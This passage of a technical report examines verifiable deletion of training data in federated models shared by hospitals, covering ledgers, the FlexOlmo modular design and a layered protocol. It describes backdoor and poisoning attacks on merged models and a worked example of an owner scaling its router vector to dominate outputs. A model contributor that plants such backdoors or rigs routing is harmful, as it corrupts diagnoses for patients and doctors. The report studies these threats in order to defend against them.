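A shared ledger is a log that several parties maintain together so that no single party can change old entries. In VeriFUL, it records signed requests, the chosen method and its settings, hashes of the models, and the results of checks. The models themselves stay encrypted outside the ledger. With this ledger, the company could not deny receiving hospital B's request or show different histories to different hospitals.

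This protection depends on how many parties run the ledger. VeriFUL suggests the company and one or two of the owners, and recommends a method called Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance for agreeing on entries. To tolerate $f$ dishonest parties, this method needs

$$n\ge 3f+1$$

parties in total. With the company and two hospitals, $n$ is 3 and $f$ is 0, so the ledger cannot tolerate a single dishonest party. If the third hospital joins, it can tolerate one.

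A ledger cannot prove that its entries are true or force the company to act on a deletion request. The company could leave the model almost unchanged and record the model's hash as the result of a deletion. The ledger would prove only that the company made this claim and when. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* therefore proposes adding zero-knowledge proofs, but it reports no measurements of a working system.

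A permanent log of deletions can itself reveal private information. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) covers ledgers that allow redaction. Redaction would protect patients' privacy but weaken the log as evidence, unless changing an entry required several parties' consent and left a visible mark.

### A separate module for each owner

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps each owner's contribution in a separate part of the model (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). Each owner receives a copy of a model trained only on public text, trains an additional module on its own data, and returns the module but not the data. The public model stays frozen during this training and serves as a common reference, so the separately trained modules work together.

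In the combined model, a router chooses which modules process each token. If $x$ is the model's internal representation of a token, module $M_i$ receives the score $r_i\cdot x$, where $r_i$ is a list of numbers that the owner trains along with the module. The output is a weighted sum of the $k$ modules with the highest scores:

$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}\text{softmax}(r\cdot x)_i\;M_i(x)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights. If an owner leaves, the company removes $M_i$ and $r_i$ and does not have to retrain the rest.

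The full model has one public module and seven modules trained on simulated private datasets, such as news, code and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method for merging separately trained models. Shi and colleagues put the gain over the public model at 41%, but the averages above show a gain of 24%.

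In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A model trained on the combined data scored 51.5 with about twice the computation, and 46.3 with the same computation but only half of the data. Removing FlexOlmo's news module made it worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks.

With this design, hospital B does not have to give the company its records, and it cannot request the deletion of data it never contributed. Withdrawing a module takes almost no computation, so deletion requests cannot overload the company. The company can also remove all of one owner's poison, including records nobody has identified as poisoned. To find the source of a wrong diagnosis, the company could run the model without each module in turn, although this might fail if two owners had planted the same backdoor.

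Strictly speaking, only the simpler version of FlexOlmo guarantees complete removal. In the higher-scoring version, the company tunes all the $r_i$ together on public text that resembles the owners' private data. After hospital B leaves, the remaining $r_i$ still reflect this joint tuning. The company can repeat the tuning after each withdrawal or skip it entirely, but skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

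To delete only record 5, hospital B has to retrain its own module. Hospital B does not depend on the company to carry out the deletion, but the other hospitals have to trust hospital B to submit a sound replacement. The company could also keep using a copy of the old module. *RouteMark* (2025) proposes fingerprints for identifying modules in merged models and considers opponents who disguise a module by pruning or further training it. Such a fingerprint might help hospital B prove that its old module was still in use.

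A module can also reveal some of its training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, gave the model the beginning of each and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. This happened for 0.7% of documents with FlexOlmo, 1.6% with a separate model trained on the mathematics data, and 0.1% with a model not trained on that data. The researchers recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive records, which would include all three hospitals.

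Separation gives less protection against malicious owners. Hospital B hands over finished parameters, so the company cannot inspect the data behind them. Attacks on other kinds of merged models show how dangerous this can be. In *BadMerging* (2024), one contributed model with a backdoor was enough to compromise the whole merged model. *RogueMerge* (2026) prepares a malicious contribution by simulating many possible ways of merging it, so the attacker does not need to know which one the trainer will use. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) explains the problem for models merged by adding up parameter changes:

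$$\Delta\theta_{\text{merged}}=\Delta\theta_{\text{clean}}+\Delta\theta_{\text{backdoor}}$$

FlexOlmo does not add modules together in this way, so these results may not carry over directly. However, a malicious owner could also exploit its router to give their own module more weight. Suppose the model uses two modules for a token, with scores of 2.0 for the public module and 1.5 for hospital B's. Hospital B's module then has a weight of 38%. If hospital B triples every number in its $r_i$, its score rises to 4.5 and its weight to 92%. The company could limit the length of each $r_i$, but a backdoored module could still do harm on inputs that the router legitimately sends to it. Shi and colleagues tested whether modules leak data but did not test whether FlexOlmo can resist a malicious owner.

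Modules are harder to separate cleanly in later stages of training. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that freezing all the shared layers worked poorly when they taught a model new skills such as coding and tool use. They therefore let each module's training change some shared layers, and averaged the resulting versions. The combined model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on everything together. If the company removes one of four modules, the changes that module's training made to the shared layers remain in the average at a quarter of their original size. The company could average the other three versions and retrain the router, but only if it had stored the versions separately.

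### What existing consortia use

*Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* names the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of US cancer centres, as an example of hospitals that train a model together without sharing patient records. The deletion procedure it describes for such a group is hypothetical.

FinTech Global's *Swift AI tests double fraud detection success* (2025) reports that the payment network Swift has tested a similar approach to detecting fraud. According to TechIntelPro, the trials involved 13 banks and 10 million test transactions, and the shared model was twice as effective at finding anomalies as a model trained by a single institution. The model learned from synthetic data, which gives no customer a reason to request deletion, and Swift planned to use real transactions next. Google Cloud describes a federated server inside trusted hardware, and PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner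 on AI Model Training* adds that the design uses secure aggregation. These measures protect each bank's data from the server and from other banks, but they do not show whether a bank's update is honest.

Five banks in Singapore have begun to pool their transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). Pooling makes it easier to inspect suspicious records, but the banks have to trust whoever holds the data.

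### A layered protocol for the three hospitals

The three hospitals and the company could combine several of these defences in the following protocol, which is an untested sketch. It uses trusted hardware in an independent data centre because proving every training step cryptographically is still too slow for most large models.

1. Register and commit. A health authority confirms each hospital's identity and signing key, so the company cannot invent a fourth hospital. Each hospital then commits to its records in a fixed order. All parties have to trust the authority, but they run the ledger together and can tolerate one dishonest member. The ledger keeps the signed commitments.

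2. Check the inputs. The hospitals verify the attestation of an isolated program and send it their encrypted records. The program compares the records with the commitments, looks for duplicates and searches for known signs of poison. It tells each hospital only whether its data passed and limits resubmissions, so that an attacker cannot practise. It reports duplicates only to an auditor, because a hospital could otherwise find out whether another one treats the same patient. Everyone has to trust the chip maker, the data centre and the experts who inspected the program. A signed summary of the checks remains as evidence.

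3. Train and attest. Each party commits to a random number before anyone reveals theirs. The sum determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the minibatches, and nobody can predict it if at least one party is honest. The program trains the model and signs hashes of the data, the settings and the result. For a small model, it could add a cryptographic proof, so that the hospitals would not have to rely on the hardware for the correctness of the training. The ledger keeps the hashes and the attestation.

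4. Accept requests by index. A patient contacts the hospital, which signs a new mask and sends it to the program. The ledger records a commitment to the mask and the date, so the company cannot deny or delay the request unnoticed. The company has to trust the hospital that patients really asked for these deletions, but the auditor can check a sample of the patients' requests.

5. Delete and prove. The program retrains every two weeks without the deleted records, which normally leaves time for testing within the GDPR's one-month limit. It encrypts each stored record with a separate key and destroys the key after the deletion, so any remaining encrypted copies become unreadable. The hospitals have to trust that no key ever left the program. The attestation links the old and new record lists without revealing what the deleted records contained.

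6. Test before release. The program measures accuracy and confidence for each disease on private test scans from all hospitals, and the auditor searches for backdoors. No hospital can veto a release alone, because it could supply false test cases. If the new model fails after hospital C's withdrawals, the company can retrain without any of hospital C's data. It should not simply keep the old model in use, since that model still contains the deleted records. After release, each answer carries an attestation of the model that produced it, so doctors can check which model they are using.

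7. Trace errors and settle disputes. If a doctor reports a wrong diagnosis, an independent arbitrator first checks which model gave the answer. The program then uses gradients, or models trained without one hospital at a time, to look for the source. If record 5 is missing, the arbitrator checks the ledger for a signed deletion request before blaming hospital B. The program can keep suspicious records under seal for a limited time if there are legal grounds. Otherwise only the commitments and signed requests remain, and they may not be enough to prove an attack.

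If the model stays accurate enough, the program can train a separate module for each hospital. The company could then remove hospital C's module and keep using the others, and tracing would take much less computation.

Adding layers does not necessarily make the system much safer. Suppose the input check misses 20% of attacks and the release test misses 30%. If they fail independently, 6% of attacks pass both. But if the release test also misses every attack that passes the input check, 20% get through. Both may well miss correctly labelled backdoors with unknown triggers. Steps 2, 3 and 5 also depend on the same hardware, so anyone who breaks its protection could read the records, change the training and forge the attestations. Outside tests provide a separate check, but a company that expects them can prepare its answers.

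The table compares the main designs on the eleven threats from the first section. "Partly" means a design stops or exposes only some versions of a threat. The entries for hardware and the layered protocol hold only if the hardware is secure and the program has no bugs. The design in the last column does not stop extraction unless the hospitals also use differential privacy, which reduces accuracy.

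| Threat | Outside tests | zkUnlearner | Attested hardware | Secure aggregation with size limits | FlexOlmo | Layered protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trainer keeps the influence of deleted data | Partly detected | Prevented, except through replicas | Prevented if the program retrains | Open | Prevented for whole modules | Prevented, except through replicas |
| 2. Trainer adds the data again under another name | Partly detected | Prevented while the dataset is fixed | Open | Open | Open | Exact copies detected |
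| 3. Trainer goes on serving the old model | Partly detected | Open | Detected if answers are attested | Open | Open | Detected |
| 4. Trainer keeps raw copies | Open | Open | Prevented | Prevented, as records stay with owners | Prevented, but some text can be extracted | Prevented |
| 5. Trainer refuses or alters requests | Partly detected | Changes prevented, refusal open | Changes detected, refusal open | Open | Open | Detected |
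| 6. Owner poisons the data | Open | Open | Open | Partly prevented | Open, but removable | Partly detected |
| 7. Owner swaps data after commitment | Open | Prevented | Prevented | Open | Open | Prevented |
| 8. Owner files spurious deletion requests | Open | Prevented | Prevented if the program checks | Open | Prevented | Prevented |
| 9. Owner files harmful valid requests | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly detected |
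| 10. Owner floods the trainer with work | Open | Open unless requests are batched | Open unless requests are batched | Open | Prevented | Prevented |
| 11. Owner extracts other owners' data | Open | Open | Open | Partly prevented | Open | Open |
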